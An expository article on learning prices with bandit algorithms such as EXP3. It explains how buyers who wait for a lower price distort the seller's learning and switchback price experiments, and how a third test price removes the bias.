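# Strategic Buyers in Online Pricing: Bandit Learning When Customers Wait for a Lower Price

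## Learning a price by trial: the bandit model and what it assumes

Dynamic pricing means changing a product's price over time, and one reason to do it is to find out what customers will pay. A web shop can do this at almost no cost by showing one price today and another tomorrow and counting the sales. Computer scientists and economists have worked out how a seller who starts with no knowledge of demand should run such trials, and have proved how much revenue the trials cost. Most of the proofs assume that each customer sees the current price and either buys or leaves for good. Real customers can also wait for a lower price, and researchers who work on strategic buyers study how much of the theory still holds when they do.

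The usual arrangement is a posted price, which the seller publishes and the buyer takes or leaves. Each buyer has a value, the highest price she is willing to pay, and only she knows it. If she has a single chance to buy, she simply buys when her value is above the price (Feldman, Koren and colleagues, 2016, *Online Pricing with Strategic and Patient Buyers*).

The demand curve, D(p), is the share of customers whose value is at least p. A seller who posts p earns p on each sale, so the average revenue per visitor is R(p) = p × D(p). Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $10. At $2, 80% of visitors buy and the seller earns an average of $1.60 per visitor. At $8, only 20% buy and the average is again $1.60. The best price, which economists call the monopoly price, is $5, where half the visitors buy and the average is $2.50.

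A seller who knew D could do this sum once and stop. A seller who doesn't know D learns only whether each visitor buys at the posted price. A sale at $5 shows that the visitor would also have paid $3, but not whether she would have paid $7. So the seller has to try prices that may turn out badly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, recounts Rothschild's 1974 result that a seller who always posts the price that looks best so far can get stuck at a bad one. If the first few visitors happen to refuse $7, the seller drops that price and collects no more data on it that could correct the mistake.

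### Prices as slot machines

Learning a price by trial is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces K machines, pulls one arm per round, and sees only what that arm pays. Each round, the gambler can pull the arm that looks best to earn money now, or try another to learn more about what it pays. In pricing, each price on the seller's list is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the payoff is the price if she buys and zero otherwise.

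Regret, the measure of success, is the revenue the best fixed price in hindsight would have earned over T rounds minus the seller's expected revenue. Suppose six customers arrive with values of $9, $5, $8, $4, $7 and $3, and the seller can charge $4 or $7. Posting $4 to everyone makes five sales and earns $20. Posting $7 to everyone makes three sales and earns $21, so $7 is the benchmark. A seller who posts $4, $4, $7, $7, $4 and $7 sells to the first, second, third and fifth customers and earns $19, for a regret of $2.

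The benchmark is modest because it is only the revenue from charging every customer the same well-chosen price. Charging each customer her exact value would have brought in $36. The sequence $7, $4, $7, $4, $7, $4 would have made $29, which is still more than the benchmark, so its regret would be negative. When values come from a fixed distribution, the benchmark price is the monopoly price, and Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, interpret regret as the amount a firm would pay to know the demand curve in advance.

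The key measure is how fast regret grows with T. If it grows in proportion to T, the seller keeps losing the same amount per customer and has learned nothing useful. If it grows like √T, the loss per customer shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 customers, the total loss is then roughly the revenue from 100 of them, ignoring constants.

### How EXP3 works

EXP3 is the standard algorithm for bandit problems in which the seller does not want to assume anything about where the payoffs come from. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set it out in four steps, given here for prices:

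1. Start with a weight of 1 on each of the K prices.
2. For each customer, draw a price at random. Usually the chance of a price is proportional to its weight, but with a small probability γ the draw is uniform over the whole list.
3. Divide the revenue from the drawn price by the probability of having drawn it. This is the price's estimated revenue for the round. Every other price gets an estimate of zero.
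4. Multiply the drawn price's weight by exp(γ × estimate / K), with revenue on a scale from 0 to 1. Leave the other weights alone.

The division in step 3 makes the estimate for every price on the list unbiased, including prices the customer never saw. Suppose the algorithm draws $7 a quarter of the time, and the current customer would buy at $7. The estimate for $7 is then $28 one time in four and zero otherwise, so it averages $7, the revenue the seller would have earned at that price.

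Auer and colleagues prove that the regret is at most (e − 1)γG + (K ln K)/γ, where G is the revenue of the best fixed price. Raising γ increases the first term because more prices are drawn uniformly at random, and lowering it increases the second because learning is slower. Choosing γ to balance the two terms gives a regret of at most 2.63 × √(TK ln K). Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, state a bound with a constant of √2 for a version without the uniform draws. Under this second bound, with ten prices, a top price of $1 and 10,000 customers, the regret is at most $679, or about 7 cents per customer. With a million customers, it is under a cent each.

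Auer and colleagues also show that for any algorithm and any T there is a problem on which regret is at least of order √(KT), so no algorithm can do much better. Suppose one price earns slightly more than the others, by Δ per customer. Telling that gap from chance takes about 1/Δ² customers per price, or K/Δ² in all. If Δ is √(K/T), that total is T, so the seller runs out of customers before finding the better price. The seller has then lost about Δ on most customers, for a regret of about TΔ = √(KT).

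### Three kinds of demand

Blum, Kumar and colleagues (2003) applied online learning techniques of this kind to posted prices. The same year, Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton published *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, which the IEEE Computer Society credits with founding the study of learning from posted prices (*Test of Time 2003 Award*). Kleinberg and Leighton let the seller choose any price between 0 and 1 and analysed three kinds of demand: all buyers share one unknown value, values are drawn independently from one unknown distribution (i.i.d.), or an oblivious adversary sets them. The adversary represents the worst case. It may choose any sequence of values, but it does not react to the prices the seller posts.

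| Buyers' values | Regret grows like | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One common unknown value | log log T | about 4 |
| i.i.d., revenue curve with one smooth peak | √T | 1,000 |
| i.i.d., any distribution | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Arbitrary, set by an oblivious adversary | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The most the seller could possibly earn on this scale is 1,000,000.

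In the common-value case, the seller loses little revenue because it can raise the price toward the value from below. A refused price loses the whole sale, whereas a price slightly too low loses only the difference, so halving the interval each time is wasteful because it risks many refusals. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) contains a short proof for Kleinberg and Leighton's policy. Suppose the seller knows that the value lies in an interval of width w. It raises the price from the bottom in steps of w². There can be at most 1/w sales, each losing at most w, so the sales lose at most 1 in total. The first refusal also loses at most 1, and it leaves an interval of width w², on which the seller starts again. From a width of 1/2, the steps are 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on, and five refusals narrow the interval to less than a millionth. After that, the seller posts the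 bottom of the interval and every customer buys.

When values differ from buyer to buyer, this trick no longer works, and the seller has to estimate revenue at many prices. With a fixed, finite list of prices, the EXP3 bound gives regret of order √T. With a continuum of prices, the seller must first choose a list, and may lose revenue because the best price isn't on it. Put k evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1. Rounding the best price down to the nearest one on the list loses no customers and at most 1/k per sale, so at most T/k overall. Learning over the k prices loses about √(kT). The two losses are equal when k = T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). For a million customers and a top price of $1, that means a hundred prices a cent apart. The argument doesn't assume that buyers' values come from a distribution, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets the adversarial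 case as an exercise, with EXP3 run on a well-chosen grid.

A better choice of grid would not help in the worst case. The revenue curve could be flat over some range except for one small bump of height Δ. Revenue can rise by at most a cent for each cent added to the price, so the bump must be about Δ wide, and there are roughly 1/Δ places where it could be. Checking each place takes about 1/Δ² customers, so checking them all takes about 1/Δ³. When Δ = T^(-1/3), that is all T customers, and a seller who misses the bump loses TΔ = T^(2/3).

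Regret can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) if the revenue curve has a single best price strictly between 0 and 1 and bends smoothly downward around it. Prices near the best one then earn almost as much, and clearly bad prices are quick to rule out. A grid of only about T^(1/4) prices is fine enough, and regret falls to about √T. Summaries sometimes quote √T for i.i.d. values without this condition, but Dai and colleagues are explicit that it is needed. For general i.i.d. values the rate is T^(2/3). Over a wider class of distributions, whose revenue is required only to fall off at least quadratically from the peak, the worst case is still at least of order T^(3/5). Even where √T holds, the constant in front depends on the distribution, as Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues note in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011), so a seller who doesn't know demand doesn't know the constant either.

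### Independent values and one-price revenue

Two assumptions here are easy to confuse. The first is that buyers' values are i.i.d. The second is that a round's revenue depends only on the price posted in that round. The seller gets p if today's buyer values the item at p or more, and nothing otherwise, whatever the price was yesterday or will be tomorrow. *Bandits with Movement Costs and Adaptive Pricing* (Koren, Livni and Mansour, 2017) describes the ordinary bandit problem as "stateless" because of the second assumption.

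Bandit theory does not require i.i.d. values. In the setting of Auer and colleagues, the payoff of every arm in every round is fixed in advance by an arbitrary rule, and EXP3's regret bound holds for any such payoffs. Values can therefore rise before Christmas and collapse in January. On a finite list of K prices, allowing arbitrary payoffs increases worst-case regret by at most a factor of about √(ln K), since the lower bound of √(KT) already applies to independent random payoffs. On a continuum of prices, the worst-case rate is T^(2/3) with or without the i.i.d. assumption. The seller does give up the faster rates possible when demand is well behaved, and the best single price for a whole year of shifting values may be a poor benchmark.

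The one-price assumption is different because the table of payoffs depends on it. Regret compares the seller's earnings with those of a rival who posts, say, $8 every day and earns the table's payoff for $8 each time. The comparison is meaningful only if that payoff is the same whether the seller posts $8 once or all year.

Suppose every customer values the item at exactly $9 and is willing to come back the next day. Values are then trivially i.i.d. If the seller alternates between $8 and $5, customers who arrive on an $8 day return for the $5 price, and the $8 days record no sales. Had the seller posted $8 throughout, everyone would have bought at $8. The revenue from posting $8 on a given day therefore depends on the next day's price, so a fixed table of each price's daily revenue cannot describe this market, even though values are i.i.d. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices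 for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (Mashiah, Attias and Mansour, 2022) studies a market of this sort, in which buyers' types are i.i.d. but buyers can wait for a later price.

Waiting customers are an example of an adaptive adversary, an opponent whose payoffs depend on the learner's other actions. The usual definition of regret has to be changed for such opponents. Waiting customers are especially troublesome for EXP3, which draws a fresh price at random for every customer and so keeps producing low prices to wait for. Feldman and colleagues find that, with a short fixed list of prices, letting buyers wait just one extra day raises the best achievable regret from order √T to order T^(2/3).

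## What changes when a buyer can wait for the lowest price

How customers wait depends mostly on what they know about future prices. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $9 today, $7 tomorrow and $5 the day after, and a customer who values it at $10 can wait until then. If she can see all three prices, she comes back on the third day and pays $5. If she buys at the first price she is willing to pay, she pays $9 today. If she knows only that the shop often has sales, she has to guess whether waiting is worth it. Researchers have modeled each of these customers, and the same prices produce different revenue and sales records in each model.

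### Window, patient and forward-looking buyers

A window buyer knows every price she might pay. She arrives on day t with value v, can stay for τ more days, and sees the prices for all of them. In the model of Feldman and colleagues, the seller's revenue from her is

min(p_t, ..., p_(t+τ)) if this minimum is at most v, and nothing otherwise.

With τ = 0, she is the ordinary buyer who takes today's price or leaves. With τ = 1, she has a window of two days. If two days tie for the lowest price, she buys on the earlier one. She doesn't mind the delay, so paying $5 in two days is as good to her as paying $5 now.

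A patient buyer buys at the first price at or below her value v and gives up after a limited number of days, so she doesn't need to know anything about future prices. Liu and Cooper defined her this way in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing with Patient Customers* (2015), and Qian, Su and Zhou use the same definition in *Asymptotically Tight Bounds on the Optimal Pricing Strategy with Patient Customers* (2025). A patient buyer and a window buyer with the same value and the same number of days buy under the same conditions, because some price in the window is at or below v whenever the lowest one is. The patient buyer pays the first such price, while the window buyer pays the lowest.

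That difference can greatly affect the seller's revenue. Suppose the lamp shop charges $9, $7 and $5 on successive days, and four customers with values of $10, $8, $6 and $4 arrive on the first day, all able to stay for three days. If they are window buyers, three of them wait and pay $5 on the last day, and the shop earns $15. If they are patient buyers, one buys each day and the shop earns $21. Lobel explains in *Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Patience Levels* that window buyers who arrive together and can wait equally long all buy at one price or not at all, while patient buyers can buy at different prices depending on their values. Lobel also notes that no empirical work on dynamic pricing had yet tried to distinguish the two behaviours, though laboratory experiments suggest that people often settle for a good enough option instead of the best one.

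A forward-looking buyer doesn't know future prices but has beliefs about them, and she values a later gain less than the same gain today. In *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024) model this with a discount factor γ below 1. If the product is worth v to her, buying it at price p after k days is worth γ^k × (v − p), and she buys now only if her gain from doing so exceeds the gain she expects from waiting.

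Suppose a shop tosses a coin each day to charge $10 or $8, and a customer with a value of $15 and γ = 0.9 arrives on a $10 day. She gains $5 if she buys now. Buying at $8 would gain her $7, which is worth $6.30 to her now if the discount comes tomorrow, $5.67 if it comes the day after, and so on. Waiting is worth about $5.73 on average over the possible delays, so she waits. Every customer with this γ and a value below $19 refuses the $10 price.

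The buyer needs the right odds for this calculation. Wu and colleagues assume that she has them, and point to price trackers such as Keepa, which publishes the price histories of products on Amazon. This is a strong assumption, although a shopper can estimate the odds fairly well from a price chart.

Mashiah, Attias and Mansour, in *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers*, study a buyer between the patient buyer and the window buyer. She has a fixed number of days to buy and doesn't discount. She knows the probabilities from which the seller draws prices, but sees each price only when its day comes. In their example, the buyer has value 1 and the seller draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1 on each of two days. She takes the first price if it is below 1/2, the average she can expect tomorrow, and otherwise waits. She pays 3/8 on average.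 A window buyer would pay less, 1/3 on average, because she would see both prices in advance and choose the lower. A patient buyer would pay more, 1/2 on average, because she would take the first price.

### Why the seller announces prices in advance

Feldman and colleagues require the seller to publish prices before they take effect. If no buyer waits more than M days, the seller publishes the first M + 1 prices at the start and then adds one new price each day. An arriving buyer can therefore always see the price for every day on which she might buy.

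Without this rule, a buyer has a much harder problem when the seller is learning. The seller sets tomorrow's price partly from today's sales. If many customers wait, sales look weak and the price may fall, which makes waiting a good idea. If most of them buy today, the price may stay up. Her best choice then depends on what the other customers do and how the algorithm responds to all of them, and their best choices depend on hers in the same way.

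Publishing prices in advance makes the buyer a price taker, someone who treats prices as given. The seller publishes the last price in her window before learning the revenue from the day she arrives, so nothing she does can change a price she might pay. She also buys at most once and never comes back, so she has no reason to influence prices after her window. She only has to find the lowest published price in her window. The seller, however, cannot withdraw a bad price once it is published, even if sales collapse before it takes effect.

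Wu and colleagues remove the same difficulty by assuming that each buyer is too small a part of the market for her choice to affect prices. She then only has to forecast the seller's random draws.

When buyers can wait, the seller observes the revenue on each day but not the revenue from each buyer. A buyer who arrives on Monday may pay on Thursday, when her money is mixed with that of customers who arrived on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If buyers can wait for up to six days, one day's revenue can depend on thirteen prices, from six days before to six days after. Araman and Fayad (2020), in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Time-Varying Valuations*, call such revenue "weakly coupled" because it depends on a limited number of neighbouring prices. They show that this holds for any stable rule of waiting, if there is a limit to how long customers stay. If the calendar is divided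 into blocks as long as the longest wait, anyone who arrives in one block has bought or left by the end of the next, so the revenue from her depends only on the prices in those two blocks.

### What "patient" and "strategic" mean in the literature

Authors use "patient" and "strategic" for different kinds of buyer, and results about one kind often don't carry over to another. Feldman and colleagues use "patient" to refer to the length of the buyer's window and "strategic" to refer to choosing the lowest price in it. Besbes and Lobel, in *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* (2015), call much the same buyer only "strategic". Liu and Zhang, in *Dynamic Pricing Competition with Strategic Customers Under Vertical Product Differentiation* (2013), use "strategic" for forward-looking customers, who maximise their utility over time. Wu and colleagues use "patience" for the discount factor, so their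 patient customer has no deadline.

The meaning of "forward-looking" has also changed. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025), it describes a single buyer who purchases repeatedly from the same seller and sometimes holds back from buying to keep later prices low.

| Work | Its word | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | strategic and patient | window buyer |
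| *Intertemporal Price Discrimination* | strategic | window buyer |
| *Optimal Dynamic Pricing with Patient Customers* | patient | patient buyer |
| Lobel | patient | patient buyer |
| Qian and colleagues | patient | patient buyer |
| Liu and Zhang | strategic | forward-looking buyer |
| Wu and colleagues | forward-looking | forward-looking buyer |
| Mashiah and colleagues | strategic and patient | forward-looking buyer with a deadline and no discounting |
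| *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* | forward-looking | returning buyer |

Araman and Fayad use "patient" in the usual sense, but they call customers "strategic" under either of two rules. One is the window buyer's rule, and under the other, a customer compares her gain from buying today with the best gain she expects later, allowing for changes in how much she values the product. Rawat uses "strategic buyers" with no reference to waiting, for customers who misstate the personal details a seller uses to set individual prices.

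### A market with a coin-flip price

Suppose one buyer arrives each day, values the item at 1, and can buy it that day or the next. The seller sets each day's price at 1/2 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and announces it a day ahead. If the price is the same on both days, the buyer buys on the first.

A buyer waits only when today's price is 1 and tomorrow's is 1/2. The coin produces the four possible pairs of today's and tomorrow's price equally often. If the four-day run below repeats, each pair occurs once every four days, so the run's averages are the long-run averages.

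| Day | Price | Next day's price | Buyer who arrives | Day's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | buys today at 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | waits | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | buys today at 1/2 | 1 (two sales) |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | buys today at 1/2 | 1/2 |

The seller earns 2.5 in four days, or 0.625 per day. The two days priced at 1/2 bring in 1 on one day and 1/2 on the other, an average of 0.75. The two days priced at 1 bring in 1 on one day and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5. From these records, 1/2 appears to be the better price, earning 50% more per day.

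In fact, a constant price of 1/2 earns 0.5 per day, while a constant price of 1 sells to every buyer and earns 1 per day. More data would not help, because these are already the long-run averages.

Acting on the records makes things worse. Suppose the seller posts 1/2 with some other probability q. The seller then records average revenue of 1 − q/2 on days priced 1/2 and 1 − q on days priced 1, so the lower price looks better whenever q is above zero. In this market EXP3 would therefore drift towards posting 1/2 almost every day, which brings in about half the revenue of a constant price of 1.

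When the same coin sets the price, patient buyers with value 1 never wait, because both prices are acceptable to them. The seller earns 0.5 on days priced 1/2 and 1 on days priced 1, the same as under constant prices. Forward-looking buyers with value 1 and no deadline never buy at 1, since they gain nothing at that price and might gain something by waiting. The seller therefore earns nothing on days priced 1. On a day priced 1/2, the seller serves that day's buyer and, on average, one more who has been waiting, for a revenue of 1. The average over all days is only 0.5, although every buyer would have paid 1 under a constant price of 1.

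### Lost revenue, misplaced sales and false refusals

Waiting does three separate kinds of damage in the window-buyer market, and a seller could fix one without fixing the others.

Price drops lose money when buyers can wait. The coin-flip seller earns 0.375 less per day than a seller who always charges 1. Of this, 0.25 is the ordinary cost of trying a bad price on half the days, since the coin-flip seller would average 0.75 even if nobody could wait. The other 0.125 comes from the drops. The price falls from 1 to 1/2 on one day in four, and each fall turns a sale at 1 into a sale at 1/2. Price rises cause no such loss, because a buyer who sees a rise coming buys today.

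Waiting also causes the seller to credit sales to the wrong day. On day 3 of the run, the seller makes two sales at 1/2 and credits both to that day's price, although one of the buyers arrived when the price was 1. This raises the average for 1/2 from its true 0.5 to 0.75.

The remaining distortion is in the seller's record for day 2, when the buyer arrived. It shows a visitor and no sale, just as it would if her value were below 1. Half of the days priced at 1 look like this, so the seller concludes that half the public won't pay 1, even though everyone would.

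The sizes of the two recording errors depend on how the seller counts sales.

| How the seller counts sales | Days priced 1/2 | Days priced 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of purchase | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| On the day of purchase, ignoring buyers who waited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the day the buyer arrived | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Truth: the same price every day | 0.5 | 1 |

Ignoring the delayed sales corrects the figure for 1/2 but leaves the prices tied, because the false refusals remain. A seller who could trace each sale to the buyer's day of arrival, perhaps through customer accounts, would rank the prices correctly. Even then, the measured gap between them would be half its true size, and revenue would still be 0.625 per day, because tracing sales doesn't recover the money lost to price drops. Feldman and colleagues prove that learning stays slow even when the seller sees both the revenue from each buyer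 on arrival and how long she was willing to wait.

Waiting can also bring the seller sales that would otherwise be lost. A buyer with value 1/2 who arrives on a day priced 1 won't buy that day, but she may pay 1/2 if she can come back tomorrow. Suppose half of the buyers in the example have value 1/2 and the rest have value 1. The extra sales to the first group then exactly make up for the lower payments from the second, and the seller earns 0.5 per day whether or not buyers can wait. Each price would also earn 0.5 per day if held constant, but with waiting the seller records an average of 0.75 on days priced 1/2 and 0.25 on days priced 1. The seller could therefore wrongly conclude that 1/2 is the better price, even though waiting has not reduced total revenue.

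Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, finds false refusals in a more realistic setting, a simulated online florist. The florist starts each season with 15 bouquets at $50 each and sells them over 20 periods. It also sells glass vases at $20, and a learning algorithm sets the discount for buying the two together. Some customers see that the discount was recently better and wait for it to return. The algorithm records them as people who didn't want to buy. If this happens often, its estimates of demand gradually become too low, but occasional waiting has little effect. Mohammadi did not fit the simulation's numbers to any retailer's records, so the results show how the bias arises but not how large it is in real shops.

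### Why a constant price avoids all three

If the price is p every day, the lowest price in any window is also p. A window buyer whose value is at least p buys on the day she arrives, because ties go to the earlier day. Each day's sales therefore come only from that day's visitors, and a visitor who doesn't buy values the item at less than p. A fixed price earns the same revenue however long buyers can wait, and Feldman and colleagues rely on this when they measure regret against the best fixed price.

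At a steady price p, the other buyers have no reason to wait either. A patient buyer who refuses p today will refuse it tomorrow. A forward-looking buyer who expects the price to last would get the same v − p later, discounted, so she buys at once if she buys at all. But if the shop has held a sale every month for years, a week at a steady price won't persuade her that the sales are over.

Mohammadi's florist can stop customers from waiting by choosing one discount for the whole season. This costs nothing in a strong market, but in a weak market, where the best discount changes as the bouquets sell, it costs 5.9% of the revenue a fully informed seller would earn.

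A seller who doesn't know demand still has to try more than one price, but doesn't have to change the price every day. Suppose the coin-flip seller tosses the coin once every ten days and keeps the price until the next toss. Only the buyer who arrives on the last day of a ten-day block can see two different prices. Average revenue is now 0.95 on days priced 1 and 0.525 on days priced 1/2, close to the true values of 1 and 0.5, and the loss from price drops shrinks from 0.125 per day to 0.0125. The seller learns more slowly, however, because ten days now include one coin toss instead of ten.

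## How waiting distorts price experiments

Waiting can mislead even a retailer that runs no learning algorithm and only tests two prices. Amazon shows every visitor the same price at the same moment, so it must test prices by changing them over time, according to Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store*. A switchback experiment switches the same product back and forth between prices. In Amazon's "random-days" version, a daily draw decides which products get the test treatment. Amazon's analyses suggest that the random-days design can cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a result, by 60%.

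Amazon Science warns about carryover, where a price affects later sales. For instance, a discount may lift sales, and recommendation algorithms may then show the product more often, keeping sales high after the discount ends. The remedy is to discard the first week of data after each switch. Waiting works in the opposite direction, because the prices customers expect later affect today's sales.

Researchers usually assume that customers don't wait for a lower price. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, show how this assumption can fail with the example of a rider who declines a fare because the platform has announced a lower one for the next block of requests. The usual defence of the assumption, which *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) also gives, is that customers don't see the price schedule and so can't react to it.

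Hiding the price schedule does not stop Wu and colleagues' forward-looking buyers from waiting, because they need to know only the odds of a discount. Liu and Zhong test for anticipation by checking whether today's sales differ between price sequences that are identical so far and diverge later. The test would miss these buyers' waiting, because they respond to the odds, which are the same in every sequence, and not to the prices the seller later draws.

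### The lowest value that buys at full price

In Wu and colleagues' basic model, the seller has an original price p and a discounted price p − ε. Each day it posts the discounted price with probability q, independently of other days. New buyers arrive daily, each wanting one unit, and all have the same discount factor γ. On a discount day, a buyer has no lower price to wait for, so she buys if her value v is at least p − ε.

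On a full-price day, buying gives her v − p. If she waits, the chance that the next discount comes after exactly k days is (1 − q)^(k−1) × q, and buying then is worth γ^k × (v − p + ε) to her today. Adding this up over every possible k gives the value of waiting:

qγ / (1 − γ(1 − q)) × (v − p + ε)

She buys at full price if v − p is at least this large. Collecting the terms in v − p turns the condition into

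v ≥ p + qεγ/(1 − γ).

A buyer at the threshold is indifferent between buying today and buying tomorrow. By waiting a day she loses (1 − γ)(v − p) and gains an expected saving worth γqε, and setting the two equal gives the same formula more directly. For the shop that tosses a coin between $10 and $8, with γ = 0.9, the extra term is 0.5 × $2 × 9 = $9, so customers with values below $19 refuse to pay $10. A ten-cent discount on half of the days would raise the threshold by 45 cents.

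### How far the estimate is off

The seller runs the experiment to find the slope of the demand curve at p, meaning how many customers it would lose by charging a little more. The naive estimate is the difference in average sales between full-price and discount days, divided by ε. If nobody waits, this estimate approaches the true slope as ε shrinks.

Suppose first that the seller can tell same-day sales, to customers who arrived that day, from delayed ones. On discount days it sells to new arrivals with values above p − ε, and on full-price days to those with values above p + qεγ/(1 − γ). These two cutoffs are ε × (1 + qγ/(1 − γ)) apart, but the seller divides by ε alone. Its estimate is therefore too steep by a factor of

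1 + qγ/(1 − γ).

If the seller sees only total sales, the error is larger because customers who waited add to the sales on discount days. Everyone with a value of at least p − ε buys sooner or later, so average sales over all days equal D(p − ε), the demand at a steady discounted price. Sales on full-price days come only from new arrivals, so all the delayed purchases land on the discount days, which are a fraction q of the total. This magnifies the gap between the two kinds of day by 1/q, and the factor becomes

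1/q + γ/(1 − γ).

| γ | q | Same-day sales | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 |

Rare discounts give customers less reason to wait, which helps a seller that can trace arrivals, but they hurt one that can't because the delayed sales pile up on fewer days. The total-sales estimate is off by a factor of 2 even in the first row, where no customer puts off a purchase she would make at full price, because customers who won't pay full price stay around until the discount comes.

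The factors grow quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.5, the same-day factor is 50.5, even though a customer who loses 1% of her gain per day by waiting is not especially patient. The factor is this large partly because the buyers in Wu and colleagues' model never forget the product or find it elsewhere. A shopper who might do either has less to gain from waiting and behaves more like a buyer with a lower γ. The formulas are also limits for very small discounts in very long experiments.

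### Cutting a price that should rise

Overstating price sensitivity can reverse the seller's decision. Raising the price p by a dollar gains a dollar from each customer who still buys and loses p from each who no longer does, so revenue per visitor changes by about D(p) + p × D′(p), where D′(p) is the negative slope of demand.

Wu and colleagues simulate a pack of candy priced at $8, with demand fitted to a published estimate that a 1% price rise cuts candy sales by 0.52%. At a steady $8, about 65% of visitors buy, and each extra dollar in price loses another 4.2% of visitors as buyers. A one-dollar rise therefore gains about 65 cents per visitor and loses 34 cents, so the seller should raise the price. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, however, even the same-day estimate of this loss is 23% of visitors per dollar, or $1.85 in revenue per visitor, so the seller cuts the price. On this demand curve,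 a cut to $7 lowers revenue from $5.19 to $4.85 per visitor, while a rise to $9 would have increased it to $5.48.

A factor of about 1.9 is enough to reverse the decision in this example. When q = 0.5, the same-day estimate reaches that factor once γ is about 0.65. The total-sales estimate always exceeds it, since its factor is at least 2. Waiting can only make demand look more sensitive to price than it is, so it can lead a seller to make a bad price cut but not a bad price rise.

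Price tests can be biased in the same direction even when no customer waits. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, study tests in which a platform raises some products' prices and leaves similar products alone. Some customers switch to the cheaper products, so the rise looks more harmful than it would be if every price went up. They fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities and found that, in every market, a test that randomized over listings could recommend changing prices in the wrong direction.

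Most online experiments don't have this problem. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that 26 experts at a workshop on long-run effects largely agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run but hurts in the long run, or the reverse. They named pricing tests as one of the exceptions, citing Airbnb's experience with "lead-day bias", a distortion that arises when goods expire, as a night's stay does.

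Supermarket data give some idea of how large a related error is. Hendel and Nevo (2006), in *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior*, followed households for two years and modelled how they time purchases around sales, including by stocking up at home. Estimates that ignored this timing overstated by 30% how sensitive demand for a product was to its own price, and by more than 200% how readily households switched to buying nothing. The 30% overstatement is a factor of 1.3, well below 5.5, though stocking up on detergent is not quite the same as waiting to buy a lamp.

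### Why two prices cannot separate patience from price sensitivity

A seller that knew γ could correct its estimate by dividing it by the right factor, but sellers usually don't know γ and can't learn it from the experiment. Suppose a shop tosses a coin each day to choose between a price of $10 and $9. It can trace arrivals, and finds that 60% of new visitors buy on $9 days and 43.5% on $10 days. Two quite different markets would produce these records.

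| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Visitors lost per extra dollar | 11% | 3% |
| Lowest value that buys on a $10 day | $10.50 | $14.50 |
| New visitors who buy on $9 days | 60% | 60% |
| New visitors who buy on $10 days | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Revenue per visitor at a steady $9 | $5.40 | $5.40 |
| Revenue per visitor at a steady $10 | $4.90 | $5.70 |

Customers in market A are sensitive to price and fairly impatient, while those in market B care much less about price but are happy to wait. In both markets, 16.5% of each full-price day's visitors come back for the next discount, so the delayed sales match too. The shop should charge $9 in market A and $10 in market B, but it cannot tell from its data which market it is in.

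Running the experiment longer would only measure the same two percentages more precisely. Wu and colleagues prove that no way of analysing a two-price switchback experiment removes the bias for every possible γ, even if the seller sees exactly when each buyer arrived. The problem remains when all buyers have the same γ and demand never changes.

### What a third price adds

The remedy is to post p, p − ε and p − 2ε at random. A customer buys if her value exceeds the posted price by at least γ/(1 − γ) times the saving she can expect from tomorrow's draw. If the shop posts $10, $9 and $8 with equal probability, the expected saving is $1 on a $10 day, 33 cents on a $9 day and zero on an $8 day. In market B, where γ/(1 − γ) = 9, customers therefore need values of at least $19, $12 and $8 to buy at the three prices. In market A, where γ/(1 − γ) = 1, they need at least $11, $9.33 and $8.

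| Same-day sales | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| $8 days | 71% | 63% |
| $9 days | 56.3% | 51% |
| $10 days | 38% | 30% |
| Drop from $8 to $9 | 14.7 | 12 |
| Drop from $9 to $10 | 18.3 | 21 |
| Twice the lower drop, minus the upper drop | 11 | 3 |

The last row gives the true slope in both markets. On a straight demand curve, the two drops would be equal if nobody waited. Waiting adds exactly twice as much to the upper drop as to the lower one, whatever γ is. If the true drop is s and waiting adds b to the lower one, subtracting the upper drop from twice the lower one gives 2(s + b) − (s + 2b) = s. This cancellation holds separately for each group of customers with the same γ, so it still holds when patience varies, even if customers with high values tend to be more patient. When the two discounts have different probabilities, the seller adjusts the weights using the ratio of those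 probabilities, which it knows because it chose them.

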